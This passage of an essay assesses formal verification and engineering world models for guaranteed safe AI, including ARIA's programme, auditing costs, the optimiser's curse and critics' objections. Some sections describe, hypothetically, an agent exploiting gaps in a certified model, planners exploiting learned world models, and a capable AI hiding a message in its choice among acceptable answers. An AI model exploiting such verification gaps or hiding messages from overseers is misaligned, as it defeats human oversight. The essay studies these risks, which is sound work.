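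Linear systems avoid this exponential growth because their effects add up. If one extra degree in module A at the start leads to 0.3 extra degrees in module B an hour later, two extra degrees lead to 0.6, and the verifier can sum the contributions of all the modules. It therefore needs one run for the middle of the range and one for each uncertain starting value, or 5,001 runs for 5,000 states. Bounding what happens between time steps takes more work, but no part of the calculation grows exponentially.

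This shortcut doesn't work when the system switches between equations. Suppose each of the ten modules has a fan that turns on at 50 °C, and every module starts somewhere between 48 and 52 °C. The fans can then be on or off in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, each with its own equations, and the set of possible temperatures splits further every time a module crosses 50 °C. Tools handle this by merging the pieces into one larger shape. The merged shape includes states the modules can't reach, and if any of those states has a module above 60 °C, the proof fails even though the system is safe.

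### What contracts, abstractions and certificates buy

With assume-guarantee contracts, a verifier checks the ten modules one at a time, which takes 10 · 100 = 1,000 cells instead of 10²⁰. For each cell, it must allow every input that the neighbours' contracts permit. Someone first has to find conditions that hold at every interface and are tight enough for the proofs to succeed, such as the 49 °C limit on the battery's casing. A large nonlinear component also remains hard to verify, because contracts don't simplify the component itself.

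Abstraction requires a proved bound on the difference between the detailed model and the coarser one, and it doesn't remove the exponential growth by itself. *Existence and Synthesis of Multi-Resolution Approximate Bisimulations for Continuous-State Dynamical Systems* (2025) takes a linear system with two variables, for which an earlier method needed a uniform grid of 400 abstract states. The new method uses a fine grid only where it is needed, which reduces the number to 171, computed in about 17 seconds. The uniform grid has 20 divisions per variable, so ten variables at that resolution would need about 10¹³ states, and removing nine tenths of them would still leave about 10¹². Replacing 96 cell temperatures with one average temperature saves far more, but the engineer then has to prove how far the hottest cell can be from the average.

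Developers can search for a proof by learning a certificate. They train a neural network to act as a barrier or Lyapunov function on a sample of states. A checker then looks for a state where the required condition fails. If it finds one, the developers add it to the sample and train the network again, until the checker finds none. Ammann proposes this method for a power grid under a neural controller.

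Checking a certificate takes little computation when it has a simple form, but the condition must still hold in every state. A checker that divided the state space of the ten modules into cells would have to check the same 10²⁰ cells. Checking a neural network is also NP-complete in general, as Sasaki and colleagues note. One of their problems is an aircraft collision-avoidance system with nine networks, each with 100 neurons that can be active or inactive, which gives 2¹⁰⁰ or about 10³⁰ patterns per network. Nearly all of these patterns can never occur because the networks have only three inputs, and good tools rule out many at once. This helps much less when a network has hundreds of inputs. The most promising way to limit the computation is probably to train a certificate for each component and combine them, as Capucci and Myers do for stability, but this works only when the components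 disturb each other weakly enough.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes the limits of current methods for building safety into training. Some need an accurate, explicit model of whatever matters for safety, some need fully known and differentiable dynamics, and others don't scale to large problems. Synthesis, which constructs a controller directly from a model and a specification, also needs an explicit and finite model. Delgrange argues for learning models instead, because these assumptions fail in open settings. Engineering libraries already supply explicit equations for machines, which makes them a natural starting point for learned certificates, but someone first has to handle events, where the equations change abruptly.

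### Petri nets and random sampling

ARIA has funded work on models that mix events, chance and continuous change. A Petri net consists of places that hold tokens and transitions that move tokens between them. In a model of a charging station, the places could be "waiting", "charging", "cooling", "faulty" and "finished", and each token could represent a battery pack. The researchers use stochastic dynamic coloured Petri nets, in which tokens also carry data, such as a temperature that changes over time, and some transitions fire at random. Twenty packs in five places can be arranged in 5²⁰, or about 10¹⁴, ways, not counting differences in temperature.

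ARIA's contribution to a team led by Jade Master is £279,000, according to the team's Manifund funding page, *Developing correct-by-construction world models for verification of frontier AI*. The team has developed a first Monte Carlo method for checking such models, which uses random runs. The method is in use in Petrinaut, a browser-based editor for Petri nets from the software company HASH (2026). Next, the team plans a logic for safety specifications that should improve on the Monte Carlo method, and theorems about composing models to "manage their state space explosion". Master expects work on checking these models to remain after the programme ends.

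Random sampling avoids state explosion because the number of runs needed doesn't depend on the number of states. If n independent runs show no failure, the probability of failure is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that it is below one in a million therefore takes three million runs without a failure. At 155 seconds per run, the time for the large grid, that is almost 15 years on one computer, or a day on about 5,400 computers, and the runs cover only the first ten seconds after each fault.

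Sampling also requires a probability for everything that varies. If only the range of a quantity is known, as with the coolant temperature, the program has to search for the worst value and can miss it. The result is a statistical estimate, not the sound upper bound that Dalrymple and colleagues require at Level 9 of their ranking. Sampling can still refute a bad design quickly, and it may be the only method available for a large irregular model. But a gatekeeper that relied on it would be running a very thorough test, and guaranteed safe AI was meant to avoid the weakness of testing.

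### Keeping a library working

Nobody can write a large model from scratch for every project, so the quality of large models depends on libraries that somebody maintains. Modelica's standard library is about as old as the language, and a new version can break older models. The libraries and tools change constantly, and automatic tests track the effects. Over nine days in May 2025, OpenModelica (2025) recorded changes to 24 libraries and two changes to its compiler. Seventy test results improved and 36 got worse. In the five days to 4 December, with 26 compiler changes and six changed libraries, OpenModelica (2025) recorded 39 improved results and 30 worse ones. These totals don't show which change caused which result. In the May period, for example, the testers also switched from a trial version of the standard library to the released one.

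For simulation this is ordinary maintenance, because someone notices the regression and repairs it. Proofs are more sensitive to such changes. Suppose 200 subsystems use the library's model of a cooling path, each subsystem appears in 20 products, and someone corrects the formula for heat flow. Without contracts, all 4,000 products need new proofs. If the cooling path has a contract and the corrected model still satisfies it, only one proof has to be redone. If the corrected path removes less heat than the contract guarantees, every user has to check whether the remaining margin is enough. A generous margin in a contract therefore makes upkeep easier, although it reduces performance.

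Verification tools also need upkeep. Sasaki and colleagues report that updates to the compiler of the Julia programming language made JuliaReach much slower, so its developers had to restructure parts of it.

There is no good public figure for the cost of all this. Casella (2016) puts the combined funding of the Modelica-related European projects between 2006 and 2016 at €75 million. That figure includes language design and tools as well as libraries, but excludes most of what companies spent on their own models.

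### Models written by AI

Ammann argues for ARIA's programme on the grounds that AI agents now produce software far faster than people can verify it. Her main example is a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of 16,000 lines, work that would take people 2 to 17 weeks. She concludes that agents should also write formal models and proofs, while a small human team steers and audits them. The Modelica Association's *Conference Brochure Lucerne 2025* is more cautious, saying that nobody can yet predict how AI will affect Modelica, but that open libraries and standard formats will be useful to both people and AI systems.

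The software example doesn't transfer directly to physical models. Anyone can check a rebuilt program by running it and the original on the same inputs and comparing the outputs. A new model of a battery has to be checked against measurements of the battery itself. A language model can therefore get quick feedback on whether a battery model it writes compiles, but much slower feedback on whether the physics is right.

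Suppose that an agent has to write the air-cooled pack's equation for a new charger. Several kinds of mistake are possible, and the automatic checks catch some of them:

- The agent writes the heat as I · R instead of I² · R. This is a voltage, so a tool that checks units rejects it.
- It leaves out the equation for the cooling path. The model then has more unknowns than equations, and the tool refuses to run it.
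- It reverses the sign of the cooling. The model compiles and the units are right, but the simulated pack heats up without limit, which anyone who looks at the curve will notice.
- It uses the average current. The model compiles, simulates and gives plausible temperatures.

The last mistake matters if the charger works in pulses, for example 200 A for one second and nothing for the next. The average is 100 A, so the model computes 500 W of heat and a final temperature of 45 °C. But heat depends on the square of the current, so the real pack produces 2,000 W half the time, or 1,000 W on average, and settles at 65 °C. A verifier would prove that the modelled pack stays below 60 °C, and a bench test at a steady 100 A would confirm the model.

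People make this mistake too, and an experienced agent may well avoid it more reliably than a tired engineer. But the checks that take no extra labour catch only the first three mistakes, so a success rate based on whether models compile would count a model with the fourth mistake as a success. A useful experiment would have to compare each generated model with measurements that the agent hadn't seen, taken under conditions different from those in its instructions.

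Delgrange proposes giving the agent a verifier. A language model would write a small world model in the language of a probabilistic model checker, the checker would report inconsistencies and counterexamples, and the language model would revise its work. This should remove many internal errors. But the paper is a proposal without experiments, and the checker can only compare the model with the specification. In the pulsed charger's case, the model matches the specification perfectly. Only the step in which the agent acts and collects new observations can reveal the missing heat, and for a safety limit that step may come too late.

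### Auditing 10,000 components

Ammann expects the trusted base to shrink to specifications and assumptions, and for software the argument is strong. If an agent writes a sorting program and a proof that it sorts, people need to read only the one-line specification, however long the program is. But the equations in a model of a physical component are themselves assumptions about the world, so a proof can't replace reading them. Although AI-written proofs reduce the human work, AI-written world models add to it unless something else checks the models.

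The size of that work can be estimated roughly. Take a library of 10,000 components, about eight times as many as Modelica's standard library had in 2019. Assume that two people audit each component separately and that an auditor works 1,600 hours a year. The hours per component are guesses:

| What the auditor does | Hours per component | Person-years for the library |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the equations and the validity domain | 1 | 12.5 |
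| Also traces the source of each parameter | 4 | 50 |
| Also compares the model with measurements | 16 | 200 |

Only the last of these audits would be likely to find the pulsed-charger mistake, and only if the auditor thought to test with pulses. If a tenth of the components change each year, fully auditing the changes takes another 20 person-years annually. If agents revised every component once a month, it would take 2,400 person-years annually.

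Errors that auditors miss also add up. Suppose the agents get one component in 20 seriously wrong in a library of 10,000, and an auditor finds 90% of the 500 errors. A world model with 500 different components from the library then has a 92% chance of containing at least one of the 50 remaining errors. If a second auditor's oversights are unrelated to the first's, five errors remain and the probability falls to 22%. Both auditors have probably learned from the same textbooks, though, so the true probability lies between these figures. Auditing a random sample isn't enough either. Finding no errors in a sample of 300 components shows, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of the library is wrong. But if 1% were wrong, a model with 500 components would have less than a 1% chance of being free of errors.

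Several things reduce the auditing work. Many components share equations and differ only in their data, such as a hundred battery cells from one catalogue. If the 10,000 components came from 500 sets of equations, fully auditing each set and spending an hour per auditor on each of the other 9,500 sets of data would take about 22 person-years instead of 200. Users also tend to find errors in popular components, and many errors don't affect a given safety claim.

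AI can also help the auditors. Ammann wants tools that surface edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, and a tool that prompted auditors to check whether the charging current is constant would have exposed the fourth mistake in seconds. The benefit depends on the auditing system having different blind spots from the system that wrote the model. Ammann lists as open questions how much AI can help, which depends on how aligned and reliable the systems are, and whether it is safe to assume that leading models will remain steerable through 2030.

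Auditors can also start from one safety claim instead of the whole library. A full audit for a car with 500 distinct components would take 16,000 hours, or ten person-years. That is practical for a car that will be in production for years, but far too slow for an AI system that needs a new world model for each task.

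## Open environments and agents that choose actions by the model

Engineering models have worked for machines whose surroundings engineers chose, whose parts they listed in advance, and whose parts did not search for flaws in the design. A general-purpose AI agent, which chooses its own actions to pursue a goal, may meet none of these conditions. Extra auditors can't solve this problem for an AI system that needs a new world model for each task.

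### What engineering models take for granted

The air-cooled pack's model treats the surrounding air as a boundary that stays at 25 °C however much heat the pack gives off. This is nearly true on an open road but false in a small closed garage. The list of components is also fixed before the simulation starts, so the model can't represent someone plugging in a second charger halfway through. No component gains anything from a gap in the model, so a clogged filter may violate an assumption by chance but won't search for one to violate.

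Designers often build machines so that assumptions about their environment hold. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, gives the example of the steam locomotive. It runs on rails and very rarely leaves them, so its safety case can ignore streets, fields and beaches.

Modelica fixes the list of parts before the run. A parameter can add or remove a component before then, but a connection can't depend on a condition that changes during the run. The tools rely on this because they analyse a model's structure only once, before the run. A modeller can still describe a changing system with equations that switch, but the tools may fail on it. OpenModelica and Dymola failed on the clutch, and Benveniste and colleagues similarly saw both tools stop at time zero on a small electrical circuit.

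Modellers usually get around the restriction by including every part that might appear and switching off the ones not in use. For example, a depot might have ten charging bays, each of which is empty or holds one of four types of pack. Forty pack models, four per bay and most of them switched off, cover all 5¹⁰ (about 9.8 million) arrangements, but they don't cover a type of pack that nobody has designed yet.

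Other formalisms allow the list to change. *An Introduction to Classic DEVS* (2017) describes a formalism for systems whose components react to events, and an extension that makes the list of components part of the model's state. Components send requests to a "network executive", which adds or removes components during the run. This works for occasional changes but takes too much effort for frequent ones. A verifier could in principle treat the arrival of a new component as another possible event, but somebody still has to describe each kind of component in advance.

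### An agent that adds parts

Suppose a delivery company asks an AI agent to charge its vans as cheaply as possible. The agent can write a scheduling program and leave it running, hire an electrician to fit more chargers, and sign a contract that lets the grid operator vary the charging current in return for a discount. The program, the electrician and the new chargers are parts of the system that no modeller listed. The contract moves the system's boundary, because the state of the national grid now affects the temperature of the vans' battery packs.

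The agent also benefits from some of the model's gaps. Suppose the safety certificate relies on every charger being capped at 110 A, at which the pack produces 605 W of heat. If the electrician connects a second charger to the same pack, each charger stays within its cap, but the pack receives 220 A and produces 2,420 W. An agent that intends no harm could still cause this, because a second charger shortens charging time and the world model doesn't contain one.

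All current into the pack passes through its terminals, so a cap there would hold with any number of chargers. Designers can often recover a guarantee by putting the check at a point that every route to the harm must pass. An agent that can influence prices or people's opinions has many routes to harm, and they may not share such a point.

### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

Even an agent that adds nothing makes the model's errors matter more, because it uses the model to choose actions. Suppose it compares 1,000 charging plans, each of which would actually heat the pack to 55 °C. The model's predictions are right on average, but each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 °C. The agent picks the plan with the lowest predicted temperature. The lowest of 1,000 such predictions is on average 3.2 standard deviations below the mean, so the chosen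 plan has a predicted peak of about 48.5 °C, but its real peak is still 55 °C. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse.

The overrating grows slowly with the number of plans, averaging 1.5 standard deviations for ten plans, 2.5 for a hundred and 4.9 for a million. But it can make a dangerous plan appear to have a safety margin. If all 1,000 plans would actually reach 62 °C, about 160 would have predictions below the 60 °C limit, and the lowest prediction would be about 55.5 °C.

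When the plans really differ, part of the winner's lead is genuine. If the real temperatures vary with standard deviation τ and the errors with standard deviation σ, the average error in favour of the chosen plan is

3.2 · σ² / √(σ² + τ²)

This is 2.3σ if τ = σ and 1.0σ if τ = 3σ. Selection therefore does little harm when the model's errors are small compared with the differences between plans.

The assumption that all errors have the same size is optimistic, since models are usually most accurate near measured conditions. Suppose 990 of the plans are ordinary, with errors of about 1 °C, and ten are unusual, with errors of about 10 °C. If all 1,000 are equally good, the agent will pick one of the ten unusual plans about 99% of the time.

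### Evidence from learned world models

Reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error, offers direct evidence of this effect. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude in their survey *Towards Safe World Models* that a model's predictive accuracy alone doesn't establish safety, partly because optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically.

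Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how often this happens. Their learned world models predict what a camera will show after a series of actions, in the compressed form an image-recognition network produces. A common planning method draws 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 whose predicted results are closest to the goal, and draws the next 300 around those. Over 30 rounds, it tries 9,000 sequences. Tian and colleagues ran the current plan in a simulator after every round, not only at the end.

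In one task, the system had to get through a door into another room. Across 148 problems, the success rate rose to 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 rounds and 28% after 60. Meanwhile, the model's predicted distance from the goal kept shrinking. The plan after 30 rounds failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved.

In seven of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner tested, the final plan failed on 14 to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%. The effect is common, but a long search does little harm with some models.

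No score that Tian and colleagues tried could reliably pick out the failing plans. The best reached 0.63, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. Limiting every action to the range in the training data reduced the share of lost problems from 52% to 37% in the door task, but left it at 16% in a task where a robot arm moves a cube. Each action in the cube task was within its range, yet the model mispredicted the combination. Modelica libraries usually record a validity domain as limits on single variables, which would miss this kind of error.

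Tian and colleagues also found a partial remedy. A small second network infers from the predicted images which actions would have produced them, and the planner penalises plans whose actions don't match. This raised success in the door task to 76%. The tasks were simulated, and most tests used a single search. A robot that replans every few steps can correct some of its mistakes, but the remedy also helped with replanning, raising success in the cube task from 70% to 81%.

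*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) describes the same problem in planners that improve a plan by small adjustments. The adjustments lead the model into states that were rare or absent in its training data, and small errors accumulate along the plan. The paper proposes correcting the planner's trajectories and retraining the model on them. This is easy in a simulator, but with a real battery someone may have to carry out the bad plan to find out what happens.

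*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the real environment ranks them in the opposite order. For systems with finitely many states and actions, it proves that exploitability is practically unavoidable when the set of policies is large. If policies may change over time without restriction, any model that ranks policies differently from the real environment, and doesn't rank them all equally, reverses at least one pair. Skalse and colleagues had studied the same question for faulty reward functions (the scores a learning system tries to maximise) and found that exploitability can be avoided when the set of policies is finite. The same conditions don't guarantee this for faulty world models.

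The theorem doesn't imply that the reversal is large or dangerous, so the paper also gives a more tolerant definition of exploitation and derives a planning horizon within which exploitation of this kind can't occur. This favours agents that plan a short way ahead.

### What a worst-case proof changes

A verifier needs a bound that holds for every plan it approves, not a model that ranks plans correctly. The bound still holds when an agent chooses among the approved plans. Suppose an agent submits 1,000 unsafe plans to a test that wrongly passes 5% of unsafe plans. About 50 will pass, and the agent can choose among them. A sound verifier passes no plan that is unsafe in its model, however many the agent submits, because each proof covers every value the model allows. This is an advantage over the learned planners, which optimise a single estimate.

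The protection holds only where the model is accurate. Suppose the agent can also set the cooling fan to any speed from 1 to 10. In the model, cooling rises steadily with fan speed, reaching 50 W per degree at speed 10. This is accurate up to speed 9, but at speed 10 the suction flattens the filter and the real value drops to 20 W per degree. For an aged pack in air at 35 °C, the verifier approves just under 125 A at speed 10, more than at any other speed. At that current, the real pack would heat towards about 97 °C. An agent that wants the fastest certified charge will choose speed 10 every time, whereas a driver picking speeds at random would choose it one time in ten.

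This also undermines the bound p + δ, where δ is the chance that some assumption behind the proof fails. Designers would normally estimate δ from ordinary use. In the example, that estimate is 0.1, but δ is 1 under the agent, because the agent's choice determines whether the assumption fails. Records of how people use a machine are therefore weak evidence of how often its model will fail when an optimiser controls the machine.

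One defence is to give the agent fewer choices, for instance by fixing the fan speed. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay by Ammann, describes an extreme version of this, meant to stop a capable AI system from hiding a message in its choice among acceptable answers. A choice among 1,000 plans can carry about ten bits. If the system must prove that its answer is the only correct one, it can only give that answer or decline, so it also has no room to exploit the model's errors. But few practical tasks have a single acceptable answer, and a commenter on the essay fairly asks what fraction of economically valuable work would remain.

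### Prediction and assurance

Zou, writing for the University of York in June 2026, separates two purposes that the phrase "world model" tends to blur. Prediction estimates how the world is likely to develop. Assurance must justify confidence that a system will stay within acceptable limits, including when conditions change or assumptions fail. A model may learn that poor visibility goes together with collisions, but an engineer who wants assurance needs to know how worsening visibility affects safety, which is a causal question.

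The difference between a correlation and a cause matters most when an agent acts on the model. Suppose a fleet's chargers reduce the current when a battery pack is hot. The fleet's records will then show low currents at high temperatures. A model that learned only this correlation would predict that a higher current means a cooler pack, and it would predict well as long as the old chargers were in control. An agent that used it to cool a pack would raise the current and make the pack hotter. An engineer's equation includes I²R as a cause of heat, so it gives the right answer for a current that nobody has chosen before.

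Learned models can also leave out information that safety depends on. Some keep only the information that helps predict reward. Wang and colleagues point out that two histories may look equivalent for predicting reward but differ in information needed to choose a safe action. An engineering model can omit a relevant variable too, but an auditor can read its list of variables and notice the omission.

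### The case that the world can't be modelled to this standard

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and that nobody has a complete symbolic description of physics, chemistry or biology. His main evidence is what engineers have achieved so far. Self-driving cars have attracted enormous investment, and lives depend on them, but none comes with a proof that it won't crash.

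His hardest case is a DNA synthesis machine that is supposed to be provably unable to produce anything harmful. He argues that determining whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating it in a human body for years. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes of a single very simple cell of two billion atoms, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The starting data for such a simulation are also missing. Google's researchers took years to map one millionth of a human brain, and the map filled 1.4 petabytes.

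Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches the world. He adds that reality is complicated and partly unknown, and he would rather people spent the time listing specific threats and examining each directly. Worden favours world models as guardrails but thinks their usual scope is too small. An AI system may cause harm through people, so a model used to veto harmful actions also has to forecast the social and mental worlds.

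Dickson wrongly says that the proposals promise zero failures. Agustín Martínez Suñé, now the science and technology lead of ARIA's programme, replied that the specification may itself contain a probability of harm, which is how Dalrymple and colleagues define it. This doesn't affect Dickson's main point, because the probability still refers to the model.

The demand for complete simulations is also too strong. Ammann argues that an over-approximation doesn't need complete starting data, and the battery proofs support this. For viruses, Ammann suggests comparing every protein a virus encodes with every protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair would let the virus in, it can't infect anyone. Requiring this would also block some useful gene therapies, and Ammann concedes that the larger scheme this is part of is too hard for current technology.

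The virus example has the kind of gap the critics worry about, because a cautious model of viral entry leaves out harms that don't require a virus to enter a cell. A DNA sequence can code for a toxin, or it can be inserted directly into a cell's DNA, as Dickson had already mentioned. Over-approximation addresses the objection that the world is too detailed, but not the objection that modellers may not know which effects to include.

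People are even harder to model. One critic commenting on the essay calls it "risible" to claim that useful sound over-approximations are feasible, and in another comment the question is how anyone would over-approximate human psychology. Dalrymple and colleagues would list each person's possible behaviours, but at the vans' depot a short list might not include an electrician connecting two chargers to one pack. If the list allows the electrician to do anything, he can also remove the cap, and no charging plan is provably safe.

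Ammann also relies on run-time monitors and backup controllers in case the model is wrong. In one design, the verifier only has to show that, over the next couple of steps, the system will stay in states from which a simple backup controller could still bring it to safety. This works for a battery, because the backup can cut the current. It works much less well for an agent in an open environment, because a backup controller can't undo a signed contract or recall a program that strangers have copied.

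### Narrow tasks and ARIA's criteria

The strongest reply concedes part of the objection. Ammann recommends the approach for fields that are scientifically well understood and not dominated by chaotic dynamics, such as electricity grids and supply chains. She doesn't recommend it for chatbots, because language is too open, or for problems that depend on what individual people do, unless their actions average out.

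Dalrymple's original thesis for ARIA set criteria for choosing the first applications. A domain should be "known in principle", so that the difficulty comes from the number of components, not from missing science or measurements. It should be "predictable in principle", so that small differences in starting conditions don't overwhelm the forecast. It should also require a high degree of trust, already have a working method to compare against, and offer problems of several sizes, from almost trivial to beyond current methods.

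These criteria are sensible, but the grid failures suggest that a model can fall short of the first even when the system seems to meet it. The physics behind the Iberian blackout was known in principle, but engineers had overlooked how its parts interacted. The thesis also lists candidates that fit the criteria poorly, including epidemics and complex business processes. People's behaviour averages out only if they act more or less independently, and in an epidemic millions of people change their habits in the same week because they have read the same news.

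Keeping a task narrow also takes continuing effort. Hatfield-Dodds observes that a user can turn an AI tool into an agent with a simple loop that asks the tool which action would be best, feeds the answer to a robot and repeats. A proof for the narrow task holds only while something prevents users from adding the loop.

### ARIA's turn to cybersecurity

None of the reasons ARIA gave for changing course in November 2025 concerns the feasibility of physical modelling, which critics had questioned. The first was that general AI models had progressed faster than expected, which had led the agency to drop its plan to train specialised ones. Dalrymple said in ARIA's interview that by then he thought it more likely than not that he would select no team for that work.

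He gave two reasons for the new choice of applications. If AI is going to change society sooner, the programme has to have an effect sooner, and information technology gives much faster feedback. He also wanted tools that help people oversee AI systems as those systems take on long research tasks. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control now send data over the internet that they once sent over dedicated wires, and more people can use AI to attack them.

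ARIA later also dropped the planned second phase of physical applications. According to ARIA's programme page, that phase was meant to demonstrate a safer way to deploy powerful AI than a general chat service. Faster progress had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous models might not become openly available. If anyone can obtain such a model, protection depends less on gatekeepers around some deployments and more on hardening the likely targets. Ammann's May 2026 thesis therefore centres on societal resilience.

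The first-phase projects on physical systems continue, and the thesis still lists energy, transport and medical devices as later targets. By November 2026 ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22m, on subjects ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android phones. Whatever its merits, this choice makes the dispute harder to settle, because the physical demonstration that might have tested the critics' claims has no funded second phase. The programme ends in 2027, and Ammann leaves open whether to invite more applications that year.

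### Is software a more closed world?

Software is clearly easier to verify than an open environment in some respects. A program's text is a complete list of its parts, and the definition of its language fixes what each part does. Attackers search for weaknesses as determinedly as any AI agent, but a proof can cover every input they might send, so within the model they cannot find one that violates the proven property.

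Ammann and Dalrymple cite HACMS, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, as their precedent. Kathleen Fisher, now ARIA's chief executive, led HACMS, so ARIA isn't a neutral judge of the programme's success. Ammann reports that its verified components withstood sustained attack by hired experts on real systems, including a helicopter. This is better evidence than years of ordinary use, because the experts were looking for flaws. Ammann adds that proof effort has historically scaled poorly with system size, and she expects AI to change this.

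One of those components was seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that keeps programs apart. Its developers publish what their proofs assume. The processor, memory, startup code and some low-level code that manages the hardware must behave as specified. Devices that write directly to memory need separate restrictions. The proofs also don't rule out every leak of information through timing.

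These assumptions are about physical objects, which also behave in ways the model leaves out. In 2014 researchers showed that repeatedly reading the same rows of a memory chip can flip bits in neighbouring rows. Security researchers have since used this to take control of computers. The effect resembles heat from a neighbouring battery, except that an attacker can trigger it on purpose.

Verified software also has ordinary bugs outside the parts that its proofs cover. In 2017 Fonseca and colleagues examined three distributed systems (programs that run across several computers) whose developers had formally verified them. They found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or return wrong results. They searched the protocols that the proofs covered for months and found no bugs there. The bugs were mostly where verified code met unverified code, such as the layer that talks to the network,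 and a few were in the specifications or the verification tools. The proofs were sound, but some of the developers' assumptions were false. Those assumptions concerned a small part of the software, which testers could then examine closely, whereas nobody has an equally short list of assumptions to check for a power grid.

Verifying software also addresses only part of the risk in a physical system. Dickson describes how engineers checked the landing software of the Perseverance Mars rover for internal errors. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to one analysis he cites, software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk.

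In its call for cybersecurity projects, ARIA asks for machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions", much as the Ariane inquiry wanted the limits of every critical device to be stated. The projects on containing AI agents could also help with physical safety, because containment can restrict an agent's actions much as rails restrict the locomotive's movement. If an agent's only output is a charging current between 0 and 110 A, the modeller can list everything it can do. If it can also send e-mail, a proof of containment covers the mail program but not what an electrician does after reading the message.
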